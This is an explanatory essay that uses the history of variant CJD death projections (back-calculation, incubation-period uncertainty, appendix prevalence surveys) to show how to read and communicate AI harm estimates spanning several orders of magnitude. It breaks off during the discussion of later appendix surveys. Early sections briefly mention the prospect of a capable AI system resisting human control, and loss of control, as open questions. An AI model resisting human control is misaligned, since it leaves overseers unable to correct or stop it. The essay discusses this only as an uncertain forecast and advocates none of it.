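# Communicating AI harm estimates that span several orders of magnitude: what the variant CJD projections teach

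## What are variant CJD and deep uncertainty, and why set them beside AI risk?

Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD) is a fatal brain disease caused by exposure to bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in most cases through eating contaminated beef. British doctors first described it in 1996. In 2000 British epidemiologists estimated that it would eventually kill between 63 and 136,000 people. The United Kingdom has recorded 178 cases. Forecasts of the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) may do also differ by factors of a hundred or more, and most concern outcomes that are still years away. For vCJD, we can compare the early range with a count from a quarter of a century later.

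### From cattle feed to 178 cases

BSE spread through cattle feed. Until 1988 British farmers gave their animals a protein supplement that rendering plants made from the carcasses of other livestock. *Bovine spongiform encephalopathy and variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease* (Brown, Will and colleagues, 2001) describes how the plants milled the carcasses, boiled them in vats, removed the fat and dried the rest into meat and bone meal. Around 1980 the plants changed their process, and an infectious agent in some of the carcasses probably began to survive it. The plants then turned infected cattle into more feed, which carried more of the agent with each round. Researchers still disagree about the original source, which may have been sheep with scrapie, a related disease, or a cow that developed BSE spontaneously. The government banned ruminant protein from ruminant feed in 1988, but BSE takes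 years to show, so annual cases kept rising, peaking at more than 37,000 in 1992 (Ritchie, Peden and Barria, 2021, *Variant CJD*).

The agent is a prion, a misfolded version of a protein that healthy animals and people already have. Prions make normal copies of the protein misfold in the same way, and the misfolded protein slowly builds up in the brain. Many people were reassured by the idea that BSE was scrapie in a new host, since scrapie does not infect humans. Then cats and zoo animals caught similar diseases, and in May 1990 the government set up a surveillance unit in Edinburgh to watch for any change in human CJD.

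On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told the House of Commons that the unit had found a new pattern of disease in ten people under 42. He said there was still "no scientific proof" that beef could pass BSE to people, but that "the most likely explanation at present" was exposure before 1989, when ministers banned the riskiest cattle offal from human food (Hansard, 1996). Laboratories soon found strong evidence for this link. In the best-known experiment that Ritchie and colleagues review, researchers injected mice with brain tissue from vCJD patients. The mice fell ill after the same interval, and with the same pattern of brain damage, as mice that had received BSE.

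By 1996, people in Britain had already eaten a great deal of infected beef. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology reported a model in which nearly 1 million cattle had caught BSE by the end of that year, compared with about 170,000 diagnosed cases. Farmers had sent most of the infected animals to slaughter before they showed any signs, and about 800,000 had entered the food chain. *Estimation of the Exposure of the UK Population to the Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy Agent* (Chen and Wang, 2014) combined diet surveys with data on the ingredients of burgers, pies and sausages to estimate that about 5 million people still alive in 2013 had eaten infected material. The estimate roughly doubles if one infected carcass could contaminate a whole batch of meat stripped from bones by machine. Both estimates put the number of people exposed in the millions, though probably not most of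 the population.

How many of them would fall ill depended on how infectious the material was and how long the incubation period (the time from infection to first symptoms) lasted. Roy Anderson, one of the epidemiologists behind the 2000 range, told the magazine Prospect that both were unknown. The standard method, back-calculation, uses the cases seen so far and an assumed distribution of incubation periods to estimate past infections, and then uses those to project future cases. A few early cases can be the start of a large epidemic if the incubation period is long, or may be a good part of the total if it is short. Brown and colleagues, writing when the British count stood at 87 cases, thought that an average incubation period of 5 to 10 years would mean a small outbreak, while 10 to 15 years could mean a sharp rise still to come.

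*Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* (Roberts, Riley and colleagues, 2025) puts the average incubation period at about 12 years in the main group of patients. That falls in the more worrying band, yet annual deaths in the UK had already peaked, at 28, in 2000. Robert Will, who led the first description of the disease, told *Prospect* that the likely reason is a strong barrier between cattle and humans, which makes it hard for BSE to infect people.

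Genes also affect whether or when an infected person falls ill. Each of a person's two copies of the prion protein gene codes for either methionine (M) or valine (V) at a site called codon 129, which gives three genotypes. About 40% of people of European descent are MM, 50% are MV and 10% are VV. The National CJD Research & Surveillance Unit's *Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Surveillance in the UK* (2025) gives genetic results for 161 of the British patients, of whom 160 were MM and one was MV. People with the other genotypes may resist the disease, or they may only take longer to fall ill. In kuru, a prion disease that spread through funeral cannibalism in Papua New Guinea, some MV people fell ill more than 40 years after infection.

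The same unit counted 178 definite or probable cases up to the end of 2023, three of them from blood transfusions. All the patients have died, at a median age of 28. The last British case dates from 2016, and the National CJD Research & Surveillance Unit (2025) had recorded no more by 10 February 2025.

### Kinds of uncertainty

An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten. A range from 10 to 10,000 spans three of them, and the vCJD range projected in 2000 spans a little over three. Ranges like these can come from more than one kind of ignorance. Roberts and colleagues forecast for a government advisory committee how many more people in the UK will develop vCJD from beef eaten decades ago, and their forecast contains examples of most of these kinds.

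Their model needs a figure for how readily people with the MV and VV genotypes fall ill. One confirmed case provides little evidence, so they tried values from 0.5% to 100% of the MM rate. This is *parameter uncertainty*, which means not knowing the value of a quantity inside a model whose form everyone accepts. *Model uncertainty* means not knowing which form of model is right. Roberts and colleagues first assumed that incubation periods follow a log-normal curve, which rises to a peak and trails off to the right, and expected 2.7 further cases. When they used a Cauchy curve instead, which allows for more extreme incubation periods, the expected number rose to 6.6 without any new data.

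*Deep uncertainty* means that experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities of its inputs, or both. Two researchers who disagree about whether a very capable AI system would ever resist human control are in this position. A better measurement of some parameter will not settle their disagreement, because they have no shared model that uses it.

A *prediction interval* is a range meant to contain a future outcome with a stated probability, provided the model is right. In the log-normal version, 0 to 9 further vCJD cases is roughly a 95% interval. The choice of model matters because switching to the Cauchy version raises the chance of ten or more cases from about 5% to about 20%.

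*False precision* means stating a figure or range more exactly than the evidence allows. Chen and Wang estimate the exposed population at 5,089,027, but this total roughly doubles under a different assumption about contaminated batches. "Five to ten million" would have better reflected what they knew.

### Reading a range that wide

A toll like that of vCJD is the product of several quantities: the number of people exposed, the chance that exposure leads to infection, and the chance that an infected person lives long enough to become ill. A tenfold error in any one of them produces a tenfold error in the estimated toll. This is why such ranges belong on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase covers the same distance, whether from 100 to 1,000 or from 10,000 to 100,000.

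An ordinary linear scale hides most of the information. On a metre rule marked evenly from 0 to 136,000, both 63 and 178 lie within the first two millimetres. On a logarithmic rule that starts at 10 and gives each factor of ten 20 centimetres, 63 falls at 16 centimetres, 178 at 25 and 136,000 at 83. The midpoint between 63 and 136,000 also changes, from about 68,000 on the first rule to about 2,900 on the second. The logarithmic scale has a drawback for anyone who must act on it, because 10,000 and 100,000 deaths look close together although they differ by 90,000 lives. It also cannot show zero.

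A single number summarizing a wide distribution could be the most likely value, the median or the mean. The outcome is equally likely to fall above or below the median. The mean averages all the outcomes, weighting each by its probability, and a long upper tail pulls it above the median, sometimes far above. In the main forecast by Roberts and colleagues, the most likely number of further cases is zero, with a probability of 48%; the median is 1 and the mean is 2.7. There is only about a one in twenty chance of ten or more cases, but those outcomes account for around half of the mean.

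Upper bounds need even more care, because the term can mean either a percentile, such as the 9 cases at the top of the 95% interval, or the output of a pessimistic scenario. Roberts and colleagues also give a worst case of 65, which assumes that MV and VV people are nearly as susceptible as MM people and have an average incubation period of about 45 years. They don't attach a probability to that number, but they point out that the scenario implies five or six cases between 2024 and 2026, and that surveillance had found no such cases by September 2025.

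### How many, and whether at all

In 2000, forecasters were estimating how many more people would die of variant CJD, a disease that had already killed people and that doctors could recognise. Many of the best-known estimates about AI instead give the probability that a catastrophe will happen at all. These are different kinds of estimate, though people often discuss them as if they were the same.

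The size of a harm can eventually be counted, but the outcome rarely shows whether the probability given to a single event was right. If a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 10% chance and it never happens, the forecast may still have been a good one. A range of 100 to 100,000 deaths can be one person's view of what might happen, whereas a range of 0.1% to 10% for the chance of a disaster usually reflects disagreement between people. Calculating expected harm, by multiplying probability by size, hides these differences. A 1% chance of 100,000 deaths has the same mean as a certain 1,000 deaths, but its median is zero.

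Until 1996, the question about BSE was whether it could infect people at all. After the announcement that year, the question was how many people it had infected. AI raises both kinds of question at once. Criminals already use AI tools for fraud, and we could in principle measure how large that harm is, while the loss of human control over AI systems may never happen. For events with no past record, forecasters use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from experts, or they ask superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions.

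### Where the two cases part

Variant CJD and AI risk are alike in some respects. Both hazards reached very large numbers of people before anyone understood them well. In both cases, the worst harm may come long after exposure, and early observations are scarce. In March 1996, about a decade after BSE appeared, ministers had ten patients to reason from. There are no cases yet of the AI harms that people fear most.

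Most of the differences make AI the harder problem. British exposure to BSE was largely over when the epidemiologists made their projections, and Chen and Wang treat it as negligible after March 1996. The number of people infected through food was therefore fixed, and the epidemiologists had to estimate it. AI companies keep releasing new systems and people keep finding new uses for them, so both the exposure and the hazard are still changing.

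Epidemiologists also knew roughly how vCJD worked. A single strain of prion caused it, and the National CJD Research & Surveillance Unit describes the cases as "remarkably uniform", so the first patients were a fair guide to later ones, at least among people with the MM genotype. AI harms such as fraud, accidents and loss of control do not share a single mechanism, and incidents with today's systems may be a poor guide to incidents with later ones.

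The two risks also differ in their upper limits. vCJD could not kill more people than lived in Britain, and it had little chance of amplifying itself, because nobody was recycling human tissue into human food the way rendering plants had turned cattle remains into cattle feed. The only firm upper limit on harm from AI is the population of the world.

The vCJD projections spanned three orders of magnitude even though the problem was comparatively tractable, so there is no reason to expect an honest range for AI harm to be narrower. The low final vCJD count reflects facts about prions and cattle, so it is not evidence of where AI harm will fall within its own range.

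In some ways AI is the easier case. Will told Prospect that the only way to learn the infectious dose for humans would be to experiment on humans, which no one would ever do. Researchers can experiment on AI systems. They can also measure uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from using an AI system, by giving the system to some volunteers and not to others. By 2000 no one could undo people's exposure from beef they had eaten ten or fifteen years earlier, but developers and governments can still change the hazard from AI, so the eventual harm depends partly on what people do after seeing the estimates.

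## Why did early vCJD projections run from dozens of deaths to more than 100,000?

The epidemiologists who projected vCJD deaths in the late 1990s had good records of BSE in cattle and a method that other researchers had developed for AIDS. But they had very few patients and did not know how long the disease takes to appear. The unknown incubation period contributed most to the wide range of projections, because with so few early cases, changing the assumed period by a few years could multiply the projected total by ten or more.

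### How back-calculation works

A person who falls ill in 1996 must have caught the infection in some earlier year. The cases in 1996 are therefore the people who caught it in 1985 and had an incubation period of 11 years, plus the people who caught it in 1986 and had an incubation period of 10 years, and so on for every other year. Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues (2002), in *The transmission dynamics of BSE and vCJD*, a review of their own group's models, write this as an integral. In whole years it is a sum:

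c(u) = Σ I(t) × f(u − t), over every year t up to u

Here c(u) is the number of cases in year u, I(t) is the number of infections in year t, and f(u − t) is the probability that an incubation period lasts u − t years. Suppose 1,000 people caught the infection in 1985, 2,000 in 1986, and none in any other year. If 2% of incubation periods last 11 years and 1% last 10 years, we expect 1,000 × 0.02 + 2,000 × 0.01 = 40 cases in 1996.

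Any two of the three quantities give the third. Back-calculation solves for the infections, and then runs the sum forwards to project later cases.

This worked well for cattle. Roy Anderson's group had more than 100,000 reported BSE cases to work with, as well as an experiment in which researchers fed cattle the brains of animals with BSE. Half of those cattle had fallen ill by somewhere between 40 and 50 months. The model fitted the national records best with a mean incubation period of five years. The group projected 7,386 cases in 1996 and 4,111 in 1997, and the actual numbers were 8,016 and 4,149 (Pattison, 1998, *The emergence of bovine spongiform encephalopathy and related diseases*).

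For vCJD the epidemiologists knew only the cases, so they had one equation with two unknowns.

### What 14 cases could mean

When the first projection appeared, in January 1997, doctors had identified 14 British patients. To see how little that number settles, pretend that everyone caught the infection at the same moment. Then the sum reduces to a division:

total cases = cases so far ÷ share of incubation periods already completed

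If 10% of incubation periods are over, 14 cases so far means 140 in total. If 1% are over, the total is 1,400, and if 0.01% are, it is 140,000. A count of 14 is equally compatible with all three totals.

A plausible incubation period can produce a share as small as 0.01%. Roberts and colleagues fitted the nearly complete British record in 2025 and got a log-normal incubation curve with a mean of 12.06 years and a standard deviation of 3.41 years. The table uses that curve scaled to different means, with its proportions unchanged, under the assumption that everyone was infected eight years before the count.

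| Mean incubation period | Share completed after 8 years | Total implied by 14 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 25% | about 55 |
| 12 years | 9% | about 150 |
| 15 years | 1.7% | about 840 |
| 20 years | 0.08% | about 18,000 |
| 25 years | 0.0036% | about 390,000 |

The mean incubation period grows by a factor of two and a half from the top row to the bottom, while the total grows by a factor of about 7,000. When the mean is long, the first patients are the few people with exceptionally short incubation periods. They are in the far left tail of the curve, where a small shift greatly changes the share of infected people who fall there.

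The small sample matters much less. There could easily have been 9 or 20 cases by chance instead of 14, but that would change each total by less than a factor of two. The 12-year row turned out to be close to the truth, since 175 of the 178 British cases came from food, but nobody in 1997 had grounds for picking it.

### The first published projection

Simon Cousens, a medical statistician at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, published that first projection in *Nature* with colleagues from the school and the national CJD surveillance unit. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology summarised it for MPs later that year in a briefing, *BSE and CJD Update*. Cousens and his colleagues assumed that vCJD came from BSE, a link that was then likely but unproven. They combined data on the 13 patients whose symptoms had begun in 1994 or 1995 with assumptions about how people's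 exposure to BSE had risen and fallen over time.

They had no measured incubation period, so they tried four. Ten years was the shortest that seemed likely. For comparison, people who had caught CJD from contaminated human pituitary hormone had a mean incubation period of around 13 years, and kuru could take as long as 30. POST gives these results for the following 20 years:

| Mean incubation period | Possible future cases |
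|---|---|
| 10 years | 75 to 213 |
| 15 years | 107 to 1,595 |
| 20 years | 162 to 12,000 |
| 25 years | 245 to 80,000 |

The lower figure only triples from the first row to the last, while the upper figure grows almost 400-fold. So a longer incubation period makes a very large epidemic possible but not inevitable. The range within each row comes from different assumptions about exposure, including how well the 1989 ban on the riskiest cattle offal had worked.

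The division above helps to explain why the timing of exposure matters so much more in the last row. If people caught the infection ten years before the count instead of eight, the implied total falls from about 55 to about 25 with a mean incubation period of 10 years, and from 390,000 to 18,000 with a mean of 25 years. Two years of doubt about when people ate the infected beef therefore changes the total by a factor of about two in the first case and more than twenty in the second.

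At the press conference, which Leff reported for *BioWorld Today*, Cousens described "an enormous range of possibilities" and said that he could not rule out a large epidemic. He did think that so few cases over such a long period excluded the most catastrophic scenarios. *Scientists predict CJD deaths for 30 years* (Arthur, 1997) gave newspaper readers a narrower range, in which the toll would "probably lie between 1,000 and 10,000". The "probably" seems hard to justify, because Cousens and his colleagues had no evidence against a mean incubation period of 10 years, and the highest total they found for that period was 213.

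POST concluded that the models were no use for precise prediction or for planning a public health response, although it expected each year's cases to narrow the range. Peter Smith, one of Cousens's co-authors, told Arthur that a clear picture might take up to four years. In 1998 Pattison, who chaired the government's advisory committee on BSE and CJD, still knew of only one published projection that was constrained by the known facts. He also raised the possibility that the first patients were unusually susceptible, for unknown reasons, and so a poor guide to everyone else. *Predictions of the incidence of new variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease* (Dealler, 1998) compared several methods of prediction, with results from under 1,000 cases to over 1,000,000.

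### From infected cattle to human deaths

Anderson's group, first at Oxford and later at Imperial College, built a more detailed model of the same process. Its members had already estimated how many infected cattle people ate and when, so they could tie human infections to the cattle epidemic. For a person of age a in year t, the risk of infection is:

I(t, a) = v(t) × β × g(a) × (infectious cattle eaten in year t)

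The cattle term comes from the back-calculation for BSE, which gave an estimate of about 750,000 infected animals entering the British food supply between 1980 and 1996. Infectivity builds up as the disease develops, and the group assumed that it rises exponentially towards the end of an animal's incubation period. Farmers sent most cattle to slaughter at two to two and a half years old, early in an incubation period that averages five years. A small number of older animals close to falling ill therefore accounted for a large part of the risk.

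The term v(t) stands for the controls on which parts of a carcass could go into human food. In *Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK* (2003), Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues let the effectiveness of these controls after mid-1989 take any value from 0 to 100%. There was real doubt about their effectiveness because some abattoirs were still separating offal badly in the mid-1990s.

The model includes an age term, g(a), because vCJD patients were so young. Their median age at death was 29, whereas classical CJD mostly affects people over 60. Young people may have been more susceptible, or they may have eaten more of the dangerous products, and the model cannot be used to distinguish these explanations. Diet surveys offered some support for the second. In the survey figures POST cites, 45% of people aged 18 to 24 ate burgers and kebabs, compared with 13% of those aged 50 to 64.

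The remaining parameter, the transmission coefficient β, converts exposure into infections. It includes all the factors in cattle-to-human transmission that nobody could measure, above all the strength of the species barrier. The group also assumed that risk is proportional to dose, so half as much infectious material carries half the risk.

An infected person then has to live long enough to fall ill. Someone who catches the infection at 50 and has an incubation period of 40 years will probably die of something else first. The model takes the chance of surviving to each age from census data. The group did not want to assume one shape for the incubation curve, so the 2003 version of the model uses a very flexible one that includes the log-normal and several other standard curves as special cases.

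Every total that follows covers only people with the MM genotype, because there were no cases in the other genotypes to compare the model with. The totals also exclude transmission from person to person through blood or surgical instruments. The group argued that the other genotypes would have fewer cases per head, whether they prevent the disease or only delay it. Even so, total vCJD cases in Britain could have exceeded the upper figures.

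### Why infectiousness and incubation trade off

Two of these unknowns turned out to matter more than most of the others. One was the mean and variability of the human incubation period. The other, which Ghani and colleagues call r, was the average number of human cases caused by people eating one infected animal that was in the last six months of its incubation period.

If we knew r, we would know roughly how big the epidemic would be, and the incubation period would determine only when the cases appeared. Without r, our estimate of the epidemic's size also depends on the incubation period we assume. Suppose one scenario matches the deaths so far, and a second has an r 100 times as large but a longer incubation period, so that the share of infected people who have fallen ill by now is a hundredth as large. Both scenarios predict about the same number of deaths to date, but in the second,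 far more people have yet to fall ill.

Ghani and colleagues plotted about 15,000 scenarios consistent with the vCJD deaths up to the end of 1999 by r and mean incubation period. The small epidemics mostly have a low r and short incubation periods that vary little from person to person, while the large ones have a high r and long, variable incubation periods. When incubation periods approach or exceed the rest of a normal lifetime, many infected people die of other causes first, so even a huge number of infections doesn't necessarily lead to a huge number of vCJD deaths.

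A good estimate of either quantity would have narrowed the range of projections, so the group looked for one. In theory r cannot be larger than the number of people who eat meat from a single animal. But one carcass might end up in many products, and the food industry was too complicated for anyone to count the people who ate them. Incubation periods for kuru and other human prion diseases gave some idea of what was possible, but those infections had reached people by other routes and in other doses, and had not had to cross from cattle to humans.

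Researchers could not estimate the incubation period from the vCJD cases either, at least until the epidemic had clearly peaked. An epidemic that is still growing may be about to level off or may have decades of growth ahead. Once it has peaked, the time between exposure and the peak directly indicates how long the disease takes to develop. *The epidemics of bovine spongiform encephalopathy and variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease* (Smith, 2003) later noted that all this modelling had relied on "few data inputs" and some important assumptions.

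### From over a million to 136,000

Because there were so many unknowns, the group used scenario analysis. The researchers chose a value for each unknown, calculated the deaths the model would then produce, and kept the scenario only if the result was consistent with the actual deaths. They did this for a vast number of combinations and reported the smallest and largest totals among the scenarios they kept.

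Their first results, in 1998, used cases to the end of 1997, by which time 23 people had died. Projected total cases up to 2040 ranged from very small numbers to over a million. This range was wider than the one from Cousens and his colleagues, despite the extra data and more elaborate model. The group had let both r and the incubation period vary widely, and the added detail did not establish the value of either.

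The better-known range followed in August 2000. HUM-MOLGEN's *A Modelling Study on Variant Creutzfeld-Jacob Disease Mortality* (2000), a notice on a genetics news site, reports that the group had tested more than five million combinations of parameters. The totals consistent with the deaths recorded by then ran from 63 to 136,000, and one infected cow could have caused no more than two human cases on average.

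The lowest projection works out to about one death for every 12,000 of the 750,000 infected cattle that people ate, and the highest to one for every five or six. Britain's recorded cases from food come to about one case for every 4,300. In 2000 nobody could directly measure how easily BSE infects people, so this ratio was uncertain by a factor of about 2,000.

The highest projection had still fallen from over a million within two years, partly because deaths had risen too slowly. In the simplified calculation from earlier, 14 cases after eight years should become about 28 a year later if the mean incubation period is 12 years, but about 76 if it is 25 years, because the share of completed incubation periods grows faster so far out in the tail of the distribution. The real count in October 1997 was 21. Slow growth therefore makes the largest epidemics less likely, but it does not rule them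 all out, because early cases rise more slowly when incubation periods vary more.

The patients' ages were the other reason. If young people had differed only in falling ill sooner after infection, the average age of patients should have risen as older people began to fall ill too. It hardly changed over the first five years. The group inferred that young people must have been more susceptible or more heavily exposed, which meant that fewer people were at high risk and the potential epidemic was smaller.

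The ceiling was very sensitive to each new year of data. In January 2000 the same group calculated that it would fall to 14,000 if the rate of cases did not rise for another year, according to FWi's *CJD toll likely to be lower* (2000). That is about a tenth of the figure the group published in August, and the whole difference came from assuming one year without an increase. Deaths instead rose from 15 in 1999 to 28 in 2000. Ghani and colleagues did not expect the rise to change the ceiling much, because most of the scenarios they had kept already allowed for it.

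### A range without probabilities

In the range "63 to 136,000", the two numbers are the smallest and largest totals among the scenarios that matched the deaths. The range is not a 95% interval, because the group gave no probability for either number or for anything in between. Nobody could work out from it whether 500 deaths was more likely than 50,000.

Counting the scenarios of each kind would not have shown how likely each kind was, because the counts partly depend on which values the researchers chose to try. Suppose they had tried every whole number of years from 10 to 60 as the mean incubation period. Four-fifths of the values would have been above 19 years, whatever the patient data showed, so most scenarios would have had long incubation periods. If they had tried more closely spaced values at the short end, more of the scenarios would have produced small epidemics.

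Unlike a prediction interval, such a range can widen but never narrow as researchers try more combinations. Its ends also depend on which values the researchers considered and how closely a scenario had to match the observed deaths before they kept it.

To get probabilities, researchers have to decide how much weight to give each combination of values. In 2025, Roberts and colleagues did this for people without the MM genotype. They weighted each pair of values for susceptibility and incubation period by how likely it made the actual record of one case in 2016 and no others, and estimated a 48% chance of no further cases. That estimate still depends on which values they included. The group in 2000 could have weighted its scenarios too, but because of the trade-off between r and the incubation period, very different totals fitted the deaths about equally well, so the weights would have come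 largely from the researchers' own opinions about how long vCJD takes to develop.

The lower end of the projection, 63 deaths in total, was out of date almost at once. It was only ten more than the 53 deaths the group had used, which were all those up to the end of 1999 that doctors had reported by March 2000. By the time The Independent covered the projection, there were 79 cases, and vCJD is always fatal.

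Anderson later told Prospect that "in a normal world we wouldn't have published". The upper end still gave some information. Others had predicted millions of deaths, and Azra Ghani told The Independent that the group could now rule out an epidemic of "many millions". She also said that any epidemic is very difficult to predict before it has peaked.

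## How did new data narrow the vCJD range, and when did they widen it?

The upper limit on deaths from vCJD fell from about 140,000 to 540 in three years, mostly because epidemiologists had three more annual counts of deaths. In the same period, pathologists began to search stored tonsils and appendices for signs of infection, which looked like a more direct way to find out how many people were at risk. But the first positive sample raised the upper limit to 2,600, and researchers still do not know exactly what the positive samples mean.

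### Three more years of deaths

Anderson's group repeated its projection as each year's deaths came in. The first bound in the table, 136,000, is from August 2000, and Ghani and colleagues later rounded it to 140,000. The other bounds come from their April 2003 update.

| Deaths included up to the end of | Deaths in that year | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 15 | about 140,000 |
| 2000 | 28 | about 50,000 |
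| 2001 | 20 | about 7,000 |
| 2002 | 17 | 540 |

The figure of 140,000 is the largest total among the scenarios that matched the recorded deaths, whereas the later bounds are the upper ends of 95% prediction intervals for future cases, so some of the drop to 50,000 may come from the change of method. The bound then fell by a factor of 7 in one year and by a factor of 13 in the next. The group attributed these last two drops solely to the falling number of deaths and the stable ages of the patients, although it had also revised its estimates of how many infected cattle people ate, and the model is sensitive to those estimates.

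Before deaths began to fall, the slow growth in cases was the main evidence against a huge epidemic. In the simplified calculation from the previous section, the 14 cases of January 1997 would have grown in four years to about 84 if the mean incubation period is 12 years, 210 if it is 15, 800 if it is 20 and 2,400 if it is 25. The actual count in April 2001 was 97. The group could not rule out long incubation periods as easily as this calculation suggests, because its fuller model allowed cases to rise more slowly at first.

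The patients' ages were still stable at the end of 2002, which still limited estimates of how many people were at high risk. By then other researchers had estimated who ate the most burgers and head meat. Diet alone could not explain why the patients were so young, so young people were probably more susceptible as well.

Deaths then fell from 28 in 2000 to 20 in 2001 and 17 in 2002. The first drop alone could easily have been chance. But in most scenarios with many thousands of deaths still to come, the annual number kept rising, and few of them were consistent with two years of decline.

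The peak also let the group estimate the incubation period from the patients themselves, which the data had not meaningfully allowed even a year earlier. Using deaths to the end of 2002, the group's best estimate of the mean was 12.6 years (95% confidence interval 8 to 35). Garske and Ghani (2010), in *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic*, had seven more years of deaths and put the mean at 11.6 years (10.9 to 12.2). That is roughly the gap between the peak of human exposure to BSE, around 1989, and the peak of deaths in 2000. Because of the trade-off between the two unknowns, the tighter estimate of the incubation period also limited the possible number of human cases per infected animal.

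Short-term forecasts had narrowed earlier. Using deaths to the end of 2001, the group expected 10 to 80 further deaths within two years and 10 to 200 within five, while its interval for the whole epidemic still ran from 10 to 7,000. The number of deaths in one year is a good guide to the number in the next, but a much poorer guide to deaths among people whose incubation periods might last another 30 years.

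Late in 1998, the group predicted that the uncertainty would stay very high for another three to five years. This was a good forecast, since the upper bound was still about 7,000 with three more years of data and fell to 540 only with the fourth. The group had also warned that mass screening for late-stage infection was unlikely to help much.

### Deaths are not infections

The new data narrowed estimates of how many people would fall ill, but the number infected remained almost as uncertain as before. *The predictability of the epidemic of variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease by back-calculation methods* used cases with symptoms by the end of 2000 and found them broadly compatible with anywhere from a few hundred to several million infections.

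The largest epidemic in that analysis was several thousand cases, even with millions of infections, because the mean incubation period would then have to be much longer than a human lifespan. Anderson's group got 50,000 from deaths over the same period, so the estimate still depended heavily on the choice of model.

Infected people without symptoms were also a public health problem, because they might pass on the infection through donated blood or surgical instruments. Chen and Wang point out that predictions from case counts cannot show how many such people there are. Researchers had to look for the infection itself to find out.

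### No positives in 3,170 samples

In vCJD, unlike other human prion diseases, the misfolded protein collects in lymphoid tissue such as the tonsils and appendix, and does so before symptoms appear. Hospitals keep samples of the appendices that surgeons remove, so pathologists could stain thin slices with antibodies and look for the protein under a microscope. They made the samples anonymous first, partly because nobody knew what a positive result would mean for the patient.

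Ironside, Hilton and colleagues (2000), in *Retrospective study of prion-protein accumulation in tonsil and appendix tissues*, reported no positives among the first 3,170 specimens. Von Radowitz and Greenhill (2000) opened their news agency report by saying that the study had left scientists "no closer to knowing the answer". This was a fair summary because, by a standard statistical rule, finding no positives in a sample of that size is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 1,000. In a population of 60 million, that would be up to about 57,000 infected people, even if the test never missed an infection.

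The test probably missed some infections, and nobody knew how early in the incubation period it begins to work. Ghani and colleagues calculated how the negative result would affect the upper bound under two assumptions. The bound falls from about 140,000 to 80,000 if the test can detect infection during the last 75% of the incubation period, but does not change if the test works only during the last 50%.

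The difference is so large because the largest epidemics in the model require long incubation periods, and the less sensitive test would miss such infections, which the survey was supposed to rule out. Suppose someone was infected in 1989, has an incubation period of 30 years, and had their appendix out in 1997, eight years after infection. A test that works for the last 75% of the incubation period can detect the infection after seven and a half years, so it would find it in the removed appendix. A test that works for the last 50% could not detect it until 2004.

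The only direct evidence about how long before symptoms an appendix tests positive came from three vCJD patients who had their appendices removed before they fell ill. *Prevalence of lymphoreticular prion protein accumulation in UK tissue samples* (Hilton, Ghani and colleagues, 2004) reports that two appendices removed up to two years before symptoms tested positive, and one removed ten years before tested negative. The negative result is weak evidence, because that appendix was removed in 1987, before the likely peak of exposure, and the patient may not have been infected yet.

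### One positive in 8,318

In 2002 the pathologists reported their first positive, one appendix among 8,318 samples, or a rate of 120 per million. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 892 per million. That is more than three orders of magnitude, about as wide as the range of deaths projected in 2000.

Ghani and colleagues fitted their model first to the deaths alone and then to the deaths and the appendix survey together. These are their best estimates of future cases, with 95% prediction intervals:

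| Period | Deaths alone | Deaths and appendix survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2005 | 20 (3 to 70) | 28 (4 to 72) |
| 2003–2008 | 40 (8 to 138) | 60 (9 to 152) |
| 2003–2080 | 40 (9 to 540) | 100 (10 to 2,600) |

The appendix survey barely changed the upper limits for the first few years, but it raised the upper limit for the whole epidemic almost fivefold. If there were many infections and few deaths so far, most of the deaths had to come later, so the estimated mean incubation period rose from 12.6 to 16.7 years. The joint estimate is a compromise, because small epidemics fitted the deaths best while large ones fitted the survey much better.

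To get these numbers, the group had to assume that the test gave no false positives and that the positive appendix came from someone with the MM genotype who would go on to develop vCJD. If the person was MV or VV, the projections for MM people were roughly the same as those based on deaths alone. Whether the upper limit was 540 or 2,600 therefore depended on one anonymous patient's genotype.

Gilbert reported in *The Times Higher Education Supplement* that the researchers "predict between 40 and 100 future deaths in total". Each number is the best estimate from one of the two analyses, not the end of a range.

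In their completed survey, Hilton and colleagues found three positives among 12,674 usable samples, a rate of 237 per million. At that rate, about 3,800 people aged 10 to 30 in Britain would be infected, with a 95% interval of 785 to 11,128. By the end of 2003, vCJD had killed 139 people of all ages.

Two of the three positives had a finer pattern of staining than the known vCJD cases, so Hilton and colleagues considered whether those two might be false positives. If only the third counts, the rate drops to 79 per million. A test that wrongly flags just one healthy appendix in 4,000 would produce about three positives from 12,674 samples even if nobody had the infection. But the pathologists had looked for the same staining in other prion diseases, cancers and inflammatory conditions, and had never found it.

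They also suggested that the unusual pattern might come from people with a different genotype. Later genetic tests gave this idea some support. According to *Public health risks from subclinical variant CJD*, two of the three positive appendices came from people with the VV genotype, in which doctors have never found a case of vCJD.

### Positives where there should have been none

Later surveys were much larger. *Prevalence in Britain of abnormal prion protein in human appendices* (Gill, Spencer and colleagues, 2020) reports the most recent one and compares it with the two before it.

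| Survey | Source of the samples | Positives | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Operations in 1995–1999, mostly on people in their twenties | 3 of 12,674 | 1 in 4,200 |
| Second | Operations in 2000–2012, people born 1941–1985 | 16 of 32,441 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Third, older samples | Operations in 1962–1979 | 2 of 14,692 | 1 in 7,300 |
| Third, younger people | People born in 1996 or later | 5 of 14,824 | 1 in 3,000 |

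If the rate from the second survey held for the whole population, about 30,000 people in Britain would have the abnormal protein in their appendix. The government's advisers then asked for a control group of people who had probably never eaten infected beef. Gill and colleagues chose appendices removed before 1980, when BSE was presumably absent or very rare, and appendices from people born after the strictest food controls came in. If BSE had caused the earlier positives, these groups should have had almost no positives. To show a real difference from the second survey, they needed to find no more than about one positive in 15,000 samples or two in 20,000, but they found seven in 29,516.

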